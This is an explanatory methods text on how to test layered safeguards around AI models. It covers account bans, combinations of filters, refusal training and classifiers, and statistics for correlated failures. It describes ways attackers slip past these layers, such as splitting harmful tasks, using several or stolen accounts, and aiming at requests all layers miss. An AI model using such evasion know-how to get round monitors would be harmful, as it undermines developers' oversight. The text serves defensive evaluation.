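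Other layers depend in turn on the account assessment. With Astra, OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context on users it considers high-risk and makes the model refuse more of their requests. Switching off the account assessment would therefore weaken both layers for those users. A tester with a new account and no history may never encounter the stricter settings.

A shared definition of harm can also make the layers fail together. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological threats to train the model, build the monitors and select accounts for review. If the taxonomy had classed a dangerous topic as low-risk, the model, the monitors and the account review could all have missed it, and shadow mode would then have recorded no flag.

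### Several accounts, stolen accounts and delay

The escape calculation assumed that each attacker has one account. If the attacker in the first case has three accounts that the developer cannot link, they can make 20 attempts and still have an account left unless the classifiers flag at least three of the attempts. This raises their chance of success from 12% to about 68%.

In *ChatGPT Agent*, the blog ailabwatch doubted for this reason that OpenAI's bans would be effective. OpenAI had said it takes measures against banned users who return through other accounts, but it hasn't published how well they work. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but developers apply the strictest checks to the tiers with the loosest safeguards, so a banned ordinary account may be easy for an attacker to replace.

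An attacker can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, codes that let software use a customer's account. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking identity at sign-up could not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer. Anthropic's verification programme requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, which would limit a thief to a week per stolen key.

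How much such delays matter depends on the kind of misuse. If biological misuse takes weeks or months, as OpenAI expects, a ban after several days could still interrupt it. In one intrusion Anthropic describes, the criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so a ban the next day would have come too late. A useful test would record the times of the first harmful answer, the first flag and the ban, and count the harmful answers in between.

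### What developers and researchers publish

No developer appears to have published an ablation of account-level controls. The closest research compares ways of detecting misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. On 50 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mainly because it refused. Splitting the questions raised the rate to as much as 50.6%, though guessing would account for some of that.

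The researchers then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries. A classifier scored each query for harm, and the system kept up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones for each user. A language model read these together and judged whether the user was harmful. The researchers compared this with judging queries one at a time. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Reviewing the user's history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained to detect such attacks.

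The comparison suggests that a strong model can use an account's history to find misuse that is not apparent from single messages. Part of the larger gain may come from the scoring, since the smaller, specially trained model's scores determined which queries Llama-3-70B read. This selection also made the user-level check depend on the message-level one, because a query with a low score might never reach Llama-3-70B. Detection became less precise when most of a harmful user's queries were innocent. Brown and colleagues assumed that each user had one stable account and did not measure how many harmful tasks a ban would have prevented.

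Developers mostly publish counts of bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users, or people opening new accounts after a ban. The totals also cover much more than dangerous requests. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

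Anthropic also reported 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. The overturned bans equal about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans, but neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users did not appeal and some of them may have been innocent. To estimate how much misuse the bans miss, Anthropic would need to test its reviewers on accounts it knows to be harmful, such as those of its own testers, and count how many they fail to find.

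## Choosing which combinations of layers to test

Three layers that can each be on or off give eight combinations, and every further layer doubles the number. The easiest layers to test in combination are those that act on single messages: input filters, refusal training and output classifiers. Even with these, testers rarely run every combination, and running only some of them can miss large losses in protection.

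### Three test designs

A single-layer test has only one layer on. Its baseline is an undefended arm, the same test with all the tested layers off.

Leave-one-out tests switch off one layer at a time and compare the results with those of the full stack. To learn what happens when several layers fail at once, testers have to run combinations with several layers off. A full-combination test runs all 2^*k* on/off combinations of *k* layers.

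| Number of layers | Single-layer tests and undefended arm | Leave-one-out tests and full stack | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 1,024 |

With three layers, the two smaller designs together cover all eight combinations, because leaving out one layer leaves a pair. With four layers they miss the six pairs, and with ten they miss 1,002 combinations.

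Developers rarely test every combination of layers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined a sample of 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that only one team had done so. At least three of the other teams had added layers one after another and measured the improvement at each step, which makes a layer's apparent contribution depend on when they added it.

### A worked example with three layers

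Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 harmful requests through every combination of an input filter (I), refusal training (R) and an output classifier (O). The numbers below are invented.

| Layers on | Breaches | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | Undefended arm |
| I | 90 | Single-layer |
| R | 300 | Single-layer |
| O | 60 | Single-layer |
| I + R | 40 | Leave-one-out (O off) |
| I + O | 50 | Leave-one-out (R off) |
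| R + O | 30 | Leave-one-out (I off) |
| I + R + O | 25 | Full stack |

Removing the input filter from the full stack adds 5 breaches, and removing the output classifier adds 15. Removing both leaves only refusal training and adds 275 breaches, raising the total from 25 to 300. A tester who ran only the leave-one-out tests would miss this larger increase and might conclude that neither layer adds much protection.

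The difference comes from the 300 requests that get past refusal training. The input filter misses 40 of them, the output classifier misses 30, and 25 requests are in both groups. So only the input filter catches 5, only the output classifier catches 15, and both catch the remaining 255. Removing either the filter or the classifier lets none of those 255 through, because the other still blocks them.

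Two safeguards could fail together if they run on the same server and it goes down, or if an engineer installs a faulty update to software they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A developer can also remove both on purpose, as Anthropic does for the vetted customers it exempts from its classifier guards.

The increase of 275 measures how much the stack relies on at least one of the two layers working. It doesn't show that the layers tend to miss the same requests. If their misses had been unrelated among the 300 requests, only about 4 would have got past both instead of 25, and removing both layers would have added more breaches, 296. To find out whether the misses coincide, testers use measures such as φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes.

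Single-layer tests can also mislead a developer about which layer to drop. Refusal training looks like the weakest layer, with 300 breaches when it works alone, but removing it from the full stack adds 25 breaches, more than removing either of the others. This is because it catches half of the 50 requests that both classifiers miss.

Adding layers one at a time doesn't give a stable measure of each layer's effect either, because the result depends on the order. The input filter prevents 810 breaches if it is added first (cutting them from 900 to 90), but only 5 if it is added last (cutting them from 30 to 25).

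### What the example assumes

Every combination in the example receives the same fixed requests, and no layer changes another layer's input, so adding a layer cannot increase the number of breaches.

Refusal training does not quite fit this assumption, because it changes the answer that the output classifier reads. A tester can therefore collect two sets of answers to the 1,000 requests, one from the public model and one from a helpful-only model, with both classifiers in shadow mode. The tester can then calculate all eight results from these 2,000 answers and the logged verdicts, without running eight separate tests. The increase of 275 doesn't depend on the helpful-only model, because refusal training stays on in every result used to calculate it.

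The shortcut fails for layers that rewrite text, such as BARBICAN's decoder. It also fails for layers that pass information to each other. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a defence with such layers for chatbots that look up documents before answering. Its input check can attach a warning to a request, which makes the output check refer the answer to a human reviewer. Removing the input check therefore also changes what the output check does.

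Adding layers of this kind can also increase breaches. In one setting of *NRT-Bench*, the simulated control room, switching on all ten guardrails lowered the breach rate by 16.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4 mini played the operators, but raised it by 9.8 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore can't assume that old results for a combination still hold.

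### Cheaper designs for larger stacks

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simulated applications with no defences, with a refusal filter alone, with usage limits alone, and with a full stack. He notes that this design cannot show whether one layer changes the effect of another. For larger stacks, he suggests fractional factorial designs, which statisticians have long used to run a chosen part of the full set of combinations, and Plackett–Burman designs, which can screen up to 11 layers in 12 runs.

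Testers can save runs with a fractional design if they assume that some of these interactions are small, which is risky for safeguards that back each other up. Suppose a tester in the worked example runs only four combinations: each layer alone and all three together. Breaches average 180 with the input filter off and 57.5 with it on, so the filter appears to prevent 122.5 breaches on average. The same calculation gives 420 for the other four combinations and about 271 for all eight. With either set of four alone, the tester cannot separate the effect of the input filter from the interaction between refusal training and the output classifier.

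Another way to save runs is to discard weak candidates before testing combinations. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a procedure that picks representative attacks, chooses preferred defences at each stage of the system, and then tests combinations across the stages. This works well for choosing among several input filters that do much the same job. However, it could discard a filter that performs poorly overall but catches the few requests that every later layer misses.

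Abdulkadir compared his full grid of 48 configurations with an automated search. The search tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts from each of his three test sets, then retested the best five on 50 prompts from each. It found configurations about as good as the best in the grid in roughly an eighth of the time. But it was designed to find good configurations, not to explore the bad ones, which a developer needs to know about before an outage. With so few prompts, the top configuration in such a search may also rank first partly by luck. At 50 prompts per configuration and breach rates near one half, chance alone often produces differences of ten percentage points.

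For a larger stack, a sensible minimum is the undefended arm, the full stack, and all the single-layer and leave-one-out tests. Testers can then add combinations that switch off related layers together, such as layers that share a server, a supplier, training data or a definition of harm. They should also test any combination that the developer gives to some customers.

### Controls

The undefended arm shows how many requests would fail without any safeguard. In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 requests produce no harmful answer even with every layer off, perhaps because the model misunderstands them. Without this arm, a tester would credit the input filter with stopping 910 requests when it stopped only 810.

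In real tests, the gap between blocking and protection can be much larger. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 attack prompts to Llama 2, an open model, with a probe as the only added safeguard. The probe blocked 514 of them, but the number of breaches was almost the same as without it, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Their undefended arm still included the refusal training Meta had built into the model. Testers therefore need to state what "undefended" means, since an arm with a helpful-only model would give a different baseline.

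Test traffic can also trigger a layer by accident, which can hide how little the other layers block. Maiorano's usage limits included a cap of five requests per second from one address. When he sent prompts faster than that, the application with only usage limits and the one with the full stack both appeared to block 98–100% of them. After he slowed down, the figures for the original prompts fell to 0% and 10%, respectively.

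Testers should check that installing their switches does not itself change how the system behaves. Before switching off any part of BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran it with their switches installed but unused, and it reproduced the recorded result for each of the 25,000 prompts. They also restored the system's stored state before each run, so that one test could not affect the next.

Repeated runs are necessary because models do not always give the same answer twice. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their model to choose the most probable word at each step, which should make its answers repeatable, but 6.3% of the answers still changed when the prompts were run again. They ran every attack search three times and reported the spread. Repeating a test is less informative when the system has no randomness. Maiorano ran each of his four simulated applications ten times and got identical counts,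 which showed that the procedure was stable but provided no new evidence about how the applications would handle other requests.

Testers usually have another model, the grader, judge the answers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their grader the same answer twice, its two verdicts on whether there had been a breach differed 4.7% of the time. Removing the input filter in the worked example changes the result for only five requests in 1,000, so errors on this scale could easily create or hide the effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore graded each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever the same text appeared, so that identical answers from two combinations always counted as the same result.

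The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader found that 167 of these were breaches, so counting the refusals as safe would have made every safeguard that let attacks through look better than it was. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and found 494 breaches, where the automated graders had found 402. Most of the 618 were hard for the main grader to judge, so the gap is probably smaller for answers in general. A tester should still have people check a sample, including some answers on which the grader seemed certain.

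### Harmless requests in every combination

Testers need both the breach rate and the false refusal rate of every combination. Yingyan He's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tests a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The attacker plants false documents in the system's library, and three layers check the retrieved documents, the links between facts, and the final answer. The thesis covers all eight combinations of these layers, with three runs of each.

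Six of the seven combinations with at least one layer on met the target for stopping attacks. Those that checked the final answer all met it by refusing 69–80% of the questions under attack, and this check reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 74 percentage points. In the main set of runs, the check withheld answers because it failed to confirm them, and it never found that a source contradicted a false answer. Filtering documents by their origin caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the same set-up, so combinations with similar breach rates could differ greatly in usefulness.

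Testers can't reliably calculate a stack's false refusal rate from single-layer tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts to Vicuna, another open model, with seven safeguards. With one safeguard on at a time, the system refused 60 of the prompts in at least one test. With all seven on, it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered with each safeguard on its own. Two of the safeguards changed the model's input or the way it produced an answer, so the layers together caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

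The measure used for harmless requests also matters. Abdulkadir ran harmless prompts through all 48 configurations and counted how often the classifier called the final answers harmful. With no safety instructions, this rate was 42% without a filter and 22% with the filter set to block at 0.5. The filter had replaced flagged answers with refusals, and a system that refused everything would probably score close to zero, so a lower rate does not show that the system works better for ordinary users.

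### Fixed requests and adaptive adversaries

Testing every combination on the same requests removes the chance variation between different samples of requests. In the worked example, the difference between 25 and 30 breaches comes from five identifiable requests that only the input filter catches. If each combination had received a different 1,000 requests, the same difference would be weak evidence that the filter helps, because two samples with equal true breach rates would differ by five or more about half the time. Even with the same requests, five catches give only a rough estimate. The share of similar requests that only the input filter catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

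The choice of test requests can decide the result. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked all 100 prompts from one kind of attack and none of the 100 from another. Prompts written to get past a particular filter will make that filter look weak and the other layers look relatively strong.

To test a combination against an adaptive adversary, which adjusts to the safeguards in place, testers let an attacker (a person or a program) search for prompts that work against that combination. The attacker should start afresh for each combination, with the same information and the same limit on attempts. If the attacker carries over what worked in earlier tests, the combinations tested later will look weaker than they are.

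Alotaibi and Ahmed's study shows how much a search's starting prompts can affect the measured breach rate. They began each search against a safeguard with the prompts produced by their search against the unprotected model, so the attacks on safeguards had more time to improve. With one safeguard, the breach rate on Llama 2 was 50%, compared with 15% for the unprotected model, so the safeguard appeared to make the model far less safe. But when they sent prompts from the search against the safeguard to the unprotected model, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% with the safeguard on, which shows that most of the apparent harm came from better prompts.

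Testers can use both approaches by running a separate search against each combination of layers, then pooling the final prompts and sending all of them through every combination. The searches show what an attacker can achieve against each combination, and the pooled prompts let testers compare the combinations on the same prompts.

Adaptive tests take much more work because a tester can't calculate the result for one combination from logs of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed used about 1.73 million trial prompts to attack the undefended model and each of seven safeguards on its own, with 100 harmful tasks and three runs of each search. At the same rate, all 128 combinations would have taken nearly 28 million. Instead, they tested the full stack, the stack without its strongest safeguard, and four pairs. A tester with a limited budget can similarly use fixed requests to explore many combinations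 and adaptive attacks to test the few that matter most.

### What it means to find no breaches

If testers make *n* independent attempts and see no breach, they can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%.

The rule comes from the probability of no breach in *n* attempts, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true breach rate is *p*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a breach for each combination. A single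 breach in 300 attempts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Attempts are often less independent than they look. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no breach of their full stack in 300 attempts on Llama 2, but those attempts consisted of three searches for each of 100 harmful tasks. If the three searches for a task usually succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent attempts, and the bound is closer to 3%. Near-copies of a prompt cause the same problem. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş sorted their 25,000 prompts into 21,807 groups of near-copies and repeated their comparisons by group, one effect that had seemed statistically significant no longer was.

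A count of zero also depends on how well the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no events. In a safeguard test, the count can be zero even though harmful answers got through, because the grader overlooked them.

The bound does not cover an adversary who switches to a method the testers never tried, even if the grader is perfect and the attempts are fully independent. The calculation assumes that the test attempts and future attempts are random draws from the same collection. Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks by one search method on Vicuna, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. A different method got 19% through with about a thirtieth of the search budget. More attempts with the original method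 would have narrowed the interval around 3% without revealing this weakness. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed described the zero in 300 on Llama 2 as no successful attack found within the search budget, and did not claim a breach rate of zero.

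## How to measure whether layers fail independently

Two layers fail independently if the second is equally likely to miss a harmful request whether or not the first caught it. To check this, a tester needs both layers' verdicts on the same harmful requests, which shadow mode provides. The tester then counts the joint misses, the requests that both layers let through, and compares that count with the number expected under independence, which is the total number of requests multiplied by each layer's miss rate.

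### Joint misses and φ

In the worked example, 900 of the 1,000 requests got a harmful answer when no layer was on. Of these 900, the input filter missed 90 (10%), the output classifier missed 60 (6.7%), and 50 got past both. If the misses were independent, the filter would have missed about 10% of the 60 that the classifier missed, so only about 6 requests would have got past both.

The correlation φ puts this gap on a scale where 0 means no association. If two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ judge the same requests, then

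joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects it for misses that coincide more or less often than they would by chance. The square root is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, because an outcome with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The equation follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds whatever the cause of the misses. A tester who has counted the joint misses can solve it for φ. Here the joint miss rate is 50/900, or 0.0556, the multiplication rule gives 0.0067, and the square root is 0.0748. φ is therefore (0.0556 − 0.0067)/0.0748, or about 0.65.

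φ can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally many requests. The filter missed 90 and the classifier 60, so the classifier cannot share at least 30 of the filter's misses. If *p*₁ is the smaller rate, the maximum is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)/(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))), which is 0.80 for this pair. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, therefore reports φ as a share of its maximum alongside the raw value. For the filter and the classifier, that share is about 81%.

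A second layer can still help when φ is positive. The filter alone lets 90 requests through, and adding the classifier cuts this to 50. But a developer who multiplied the miss rates would have expected only 6. The classifier misses 56% of the requests that get past the filter, compared with 6.7% of all 900 requests.

With three layers, even a complete set of pairwise results doesn't determine the stack's joint miss rate. In the example, the filter and refusal training both miss 40 requests, the filter and the classifier both miss 50, and refusal training and the classifier both miss 30. Anywhere from 20 to 30 requests could get past all three layers without changing those counts. The actual number is 25, which a tester can find only by counting the requests that all three miss.

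### Which requests to count

The calculation leaves out the 100 requests that produced no harmful answer even without safeguards. Including such requests can make independent layers look correlated. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 requests would succeed against the unprotected model, and two layers each independently miss half of those 200. Each layer alone allows 100 breaches, and both together allow 50. φ is 0 among the 200 requests but 0.44 among all 1,000, because both layers appear to block the 800 requests that would have failed anyway.

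*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a φ of 1 between two safeguards tested on 800 shared prompts. Neither safeguard blocked any of the prompts, so the model gave the same answers it would have given without them. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also sending the shared prompts to the unprotected model, which exposes such pairs.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a miss. Yang studied safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The safeguards were a set of fixed rules and several language models acting as judges, and any of them could refer an action to a human by returning the verdict "review". Counting these referrals as catches rather than misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, always in favour of the judge that referred most often. The same choice arises for an input filter that passes doubtful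 requests to a slower check. If nothing performs that check, the request gets through.

### How difficulty alone creates correlation

Two layers can have a high φ without sharing any flaw, because some requests are harder to catch than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for systems that run several separately written computer programs for the same job and take a majority vote.

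For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the probability that both fail on that input is θ². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The multiplication rule gives only the square of the average, so it understates joint failures by the variance of θ and is correct only if every input is equally hard.

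The same arithmetic applies to two safeguard layers that have higher miss rates on the same requests. In this invented example, the layers miss independently within each group of requests.

| Requests | Share of all requests | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each layer misses 10% of requests overall, so the joint miss rate would be 1% if the layers failed independently. The actual rate is 6.8%, and φ is 0.64. The filter and the classifier in the worked example have almost the same φ, 0.65, so that value doesn't prove that they share a weakness beyond the same requests being hard for both.

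φ also depends on the mix of requests in the test. If only 1% of the requests were hard, the same two layers would have a φ of 0.23. If all of them were hard, φ would be 0, because difficulty would no longer vary, yet 67% of the requests would get past both layers. An attacker is free to send only hard requests. A low φ is therefore reassuring only if the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send.

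Layers can jointly miss fewer requests than the multiplication rule predicts if they tend to miss different ones. Suppose each layer still misses 82% of a hard tenth of requests and 2% of the rest, but the two hard tenths do not overlap. The joint miss rate falls to 0.36%, below the 1% that independence would give. Eckhardt and Lee's result rules this out on average for programs drawn from one population of programmers, but a developer can try to build layers that differ more than such programs do.

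In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and the researchers ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. The students largely agreed on which parts of the problem had been hardest.

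To estimate how much of a correlation comes from difficulty, testers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the two layers being compared. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the share of attacks on each harmful task that succeeded against the unprotected model. They also fitted a statistical model with one difficulty for each task, shared by all safeguards, and one strength for each safeguard. In that model, safeguards fail independently once the task is fixed, so the φ it predicts is what difficulty alone would produce, and any excess in the measured φ needs another explanation.

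Yang instead scored each case by how many of the other layers missed it. This score explained about 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers contributed to it and what counted as a miss. Yang concluded that the data were insufficient to determine how much of the excess was due to difficulty.

What a developer should do about breaches depends on why the layers failed together, even though the cause doesn't change the number of breaches in the test. If two classifiers fail together because they learned from the same flawed data, retraining one on different data may help. If the requests are hard for any classifier that reads a single message, a third such classifier will probably miss them too, and reviewing the user's whole history may work better.

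### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Layers misjudge the same requests because some requests are harder to judge than others. A common-cause failure can also disable several layers for every request, as when a shared server crashes. The same problem affects redundant hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one type of vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

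Reliability engineers describe this risk with the beta factor, β. Yang, citing the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, defines it as the probability that a common cause also disables the other channels (here, the other layers). In the simplest model, a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable all the layers, and the remaining failures are independent. Suppose two layers each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%. Common causes make both fail 0.1% of the time, and independent failures add 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two failure rates. A third layer of the same kind would lower it only to about 0.1%, so after two layers the developer gains far more by removing the common cause than by adding another layer.

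To estimate β, a developer has to trace failures to their causes, because a table of joint misses is not enough. In the worked example, the classifier misses 56% of what the filter misses, and the filter misses 83% of what the classifier misses. Neither figure is β, since some of these joint misses may come from difficulty and a few from chance.

φ has the opposite limitation. If every server is running during a test, the logs contain no outages, so a stack with a φ of 0 can still fail all at once. To find this kind of common cause, developers have to look at which servers, software and suppliers the layers share.

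### Shared causes in AI safeguards

Other shared causes do raise φ, because they make layers misjudge the same requests. One is a shared or closely related base model, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier that guards it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that an input that fools one provider's model will also fool a judge model from that provider. They call this a known way for the multiplication rule to fail but do not measure how often it happens.

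Shared training data can have the same effect even if the base models differ. If one language model writes the training examples for both an input filter and an output classifier, neither is trained on phrasing that the model never produces. A written policy affects even more of the stack. For example, a mistake in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats could have caused errors in every layer of ChatGPT agent that relied on it.

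Layers can also share gaps in coverage. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. They argue that if the input classifier cannot read it, the output classifier cannot either. A developer who multiplied miss rates from English tests would then badly underestimate breaches among Telugu speakers. Testers can check for such gaps by calculating joint miss rates separately for each language and topic, because a small group of requests hardly affects the overall rate.

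Dung and Mai call a condition a general failure mode if it defeats many different techniques, and a specific failure mode if it affects only a narrow family of similar techniques. A topic missing from the policy is a general failure mode because it can defeat a word filter, a neural classifier and a human reviewer at once.

The guarded model itself might be another shared cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected this because all their safeguards surrounded the same model, and earlier research had found that a model's safety behaviour depends mostly on the first few words of its answer. A prompt that gets the model past those words might also cause errors in a probe that reads its activations or a filter that uses its word probabilities. However, difficulty accounted for most of the correlation in their results, without this explanation. To test whether the model contributes, they suggest strengthening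 its own safety training, leaving the other safeguards unchanged, and checking whether the correlation between those safeguards falls.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

φ does not tell a developer how many layers' worth of protection a stack provides. Yang's number of multiplication-equivalent layers does. It is the number of independent layers, all equally strong, that would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack:

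ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates).

By the multiplication rule, if *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of the requests, a share *g*^*n* gets past all of them. Setting *g*^*n* equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for *n* gives the formula. Yang uses the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates for *g* because the count then equals the real number of layers whenever their misses are independent, even if some layers are stronger than others.

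If one layer misses only what the other also misses, the count should arguably be 1, but it is higher when the layers differ in strength. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest single miss rate, so the count cannot fall below ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates).

| Pair of layers | Single miss rates | Joint miss rate | φ | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
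| Independent | 10% and 10% | 1% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlated only through difficulty | 10% and 10% | 6.8% | 0.64 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Filter and classifier in the worked example | 10% and 6.7% | 5.6% | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Identical misses | 10% and 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The filter and the classifier together therefore count as about 1.15 layers. The count would be 1.08 if the filter also missed everything the classifier missed, and 2 if the two failed independently, so the measured count is about 8% of the way from the floor to the maximum. Adding refusal training raises the count for the whole stack to 1.76, compared with a floor of 1.33 and a maximum of 3 under independence.

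The floor matters most when one layer is very weak. Yang included a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Pairing it with each of the judges gave floors of 1.83 to 1.88, so even complete overlap would have looked like nearly two layers.

The count measures how independently the layers fail, not how many requests they catch. Two independent layers that each miss half of all requests count as 2, but a quarter of requests get past both. Two layers that each miss 1% of requests and share nine tenths of their misses count as only 1.02, but just 0.9% of requests get past both. A developer choosing between these pairs should look at the joint miss rate first.

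### The same task, the same prompt and the whole stack

The calculations so far assume that both layers judge the same prompts. Tests with an adaptive adversary often break this assumption because the attacker writes different prompts for each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that such tests can measure.

| Quantity | Prompts in the test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
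| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | A separate search against each layer | Can an attacker get the same harmful tasks past each layer? |
| Prompt-level co-failure | The same prompts for both layers | Do both layers miss the same prompt? |
| Assembled-stack residual | A search against the whole stack | How often does an attacker beat the deployed system? |

The equation for φ and the joint miss rate describes what gets past both layers in the second case only. A tester can also calculate φ in the first case, but there it measures whether an attacker can get the same tasks past each layer, possibly with quite different prompts.

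Suppose an attacker searches for prompts for 100 harmful tasks, first against the filter alone and then against the classifier alone, and succeeds on the same 60 tasks each time. The two layers fail on the same tasks, but each might still catch every prompt written to beat the other. Against both layers together, the attacker might combine the two methods and succeed on all 60 tasks, or find that the methods are incompatible and succeed on none.

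The prediction can also be too low. Suppose each search runs out of attempts early, so the attacker gets 30 tasks past the filter and a different 30 past the classifier. A developer who counted only tasks on both lists would predict no breaches. But if each successful prompt would also have passed the other layer, the attacker already has the prompts to get 60 tasks past the stack.

Prompt-level results don't determine how often attacks breach the assembled stack either. An attacker facing the whole stack will look for prompts that both layers miss, and may find many more than the test set contained. The layers may also change each other's input, as an added instruction to refuse does. Yang tested fixed actions without an adaptive adversary, and warns that a count near two layers offers no assurance against an attack aimed at what both layers miss.

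Comparisons by task need their own baseline because an attack that succeeds on easy tasks and fails on hard ones will produce similar lists of successes whichever safeguard it faces. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the same search several times against the unprotected model and calculated φ between the runs. It averaged 0.62 in their main experiment. A tester could attribute the similarity between two safeguards' results to something the safeguards share only if their φ was clearly above that baseline.

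### Layers that almost never miss

φ is least informative for the layers a developer most wants to rely on. If a layer never misses, its misses have no variance, the square root in the equation is zero, and φ is undefined. If it misses very rarely, φ exists but is easy to misread.

Suppose a weak layer misses 74 of 100 harmful requests and a strong one misses 3. If the weak layer also misses all 3, φ is only 0.10, the highest value these miss rates allow. A reader who did not know the maximum would think the layers were nearly independent. Dividing φ by its maximum corrects that impression, but a single request can still change the result substantially. If the weak layer had caught one of the 3, φ would have been −0.03.

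Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with their strongest safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers. On Llama 2 it let through about 1% of attacks. When they compared its misses between repeated runs of the same search, the three values of φ were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. They conclude that this kind of analysis works only when safeguards are weak, and they leave the problem unsolved.

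Testing more requests helps, but the number needed grows quickly. If two layers each miss 1% independently, a tester should expect one joint miss in 10,000 harmful requests. If the test finds no joint misses, it gives only a lower bound on Yang's count. If two layers each miss 10 of 100 requests but never the same one, their joint miss rate could still be as high as 3%, so the count could be as low as about 1.5.

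Small samples also make it easy to mistake a failure to detect correlation for independence. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and any of the four judges, then used the odds ratio to check whether the data could establish independence. This ratio divides the odds that one layer misses a request when the other has missed it by the odds when the other has caught it. It is 1 under independence and 100 for the filter and the classifier in the worked example. Yang had decided beforehand that a ratio between 0.5 and 2 would count as independent. For three of the four pairs, the margin of error would have been too wide to meet this criterion even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1, and the fourth pair failed as well. A looser criterion, an absolute value of φ below 0.30, could not establish independence because two clearly correlated judges also met it.

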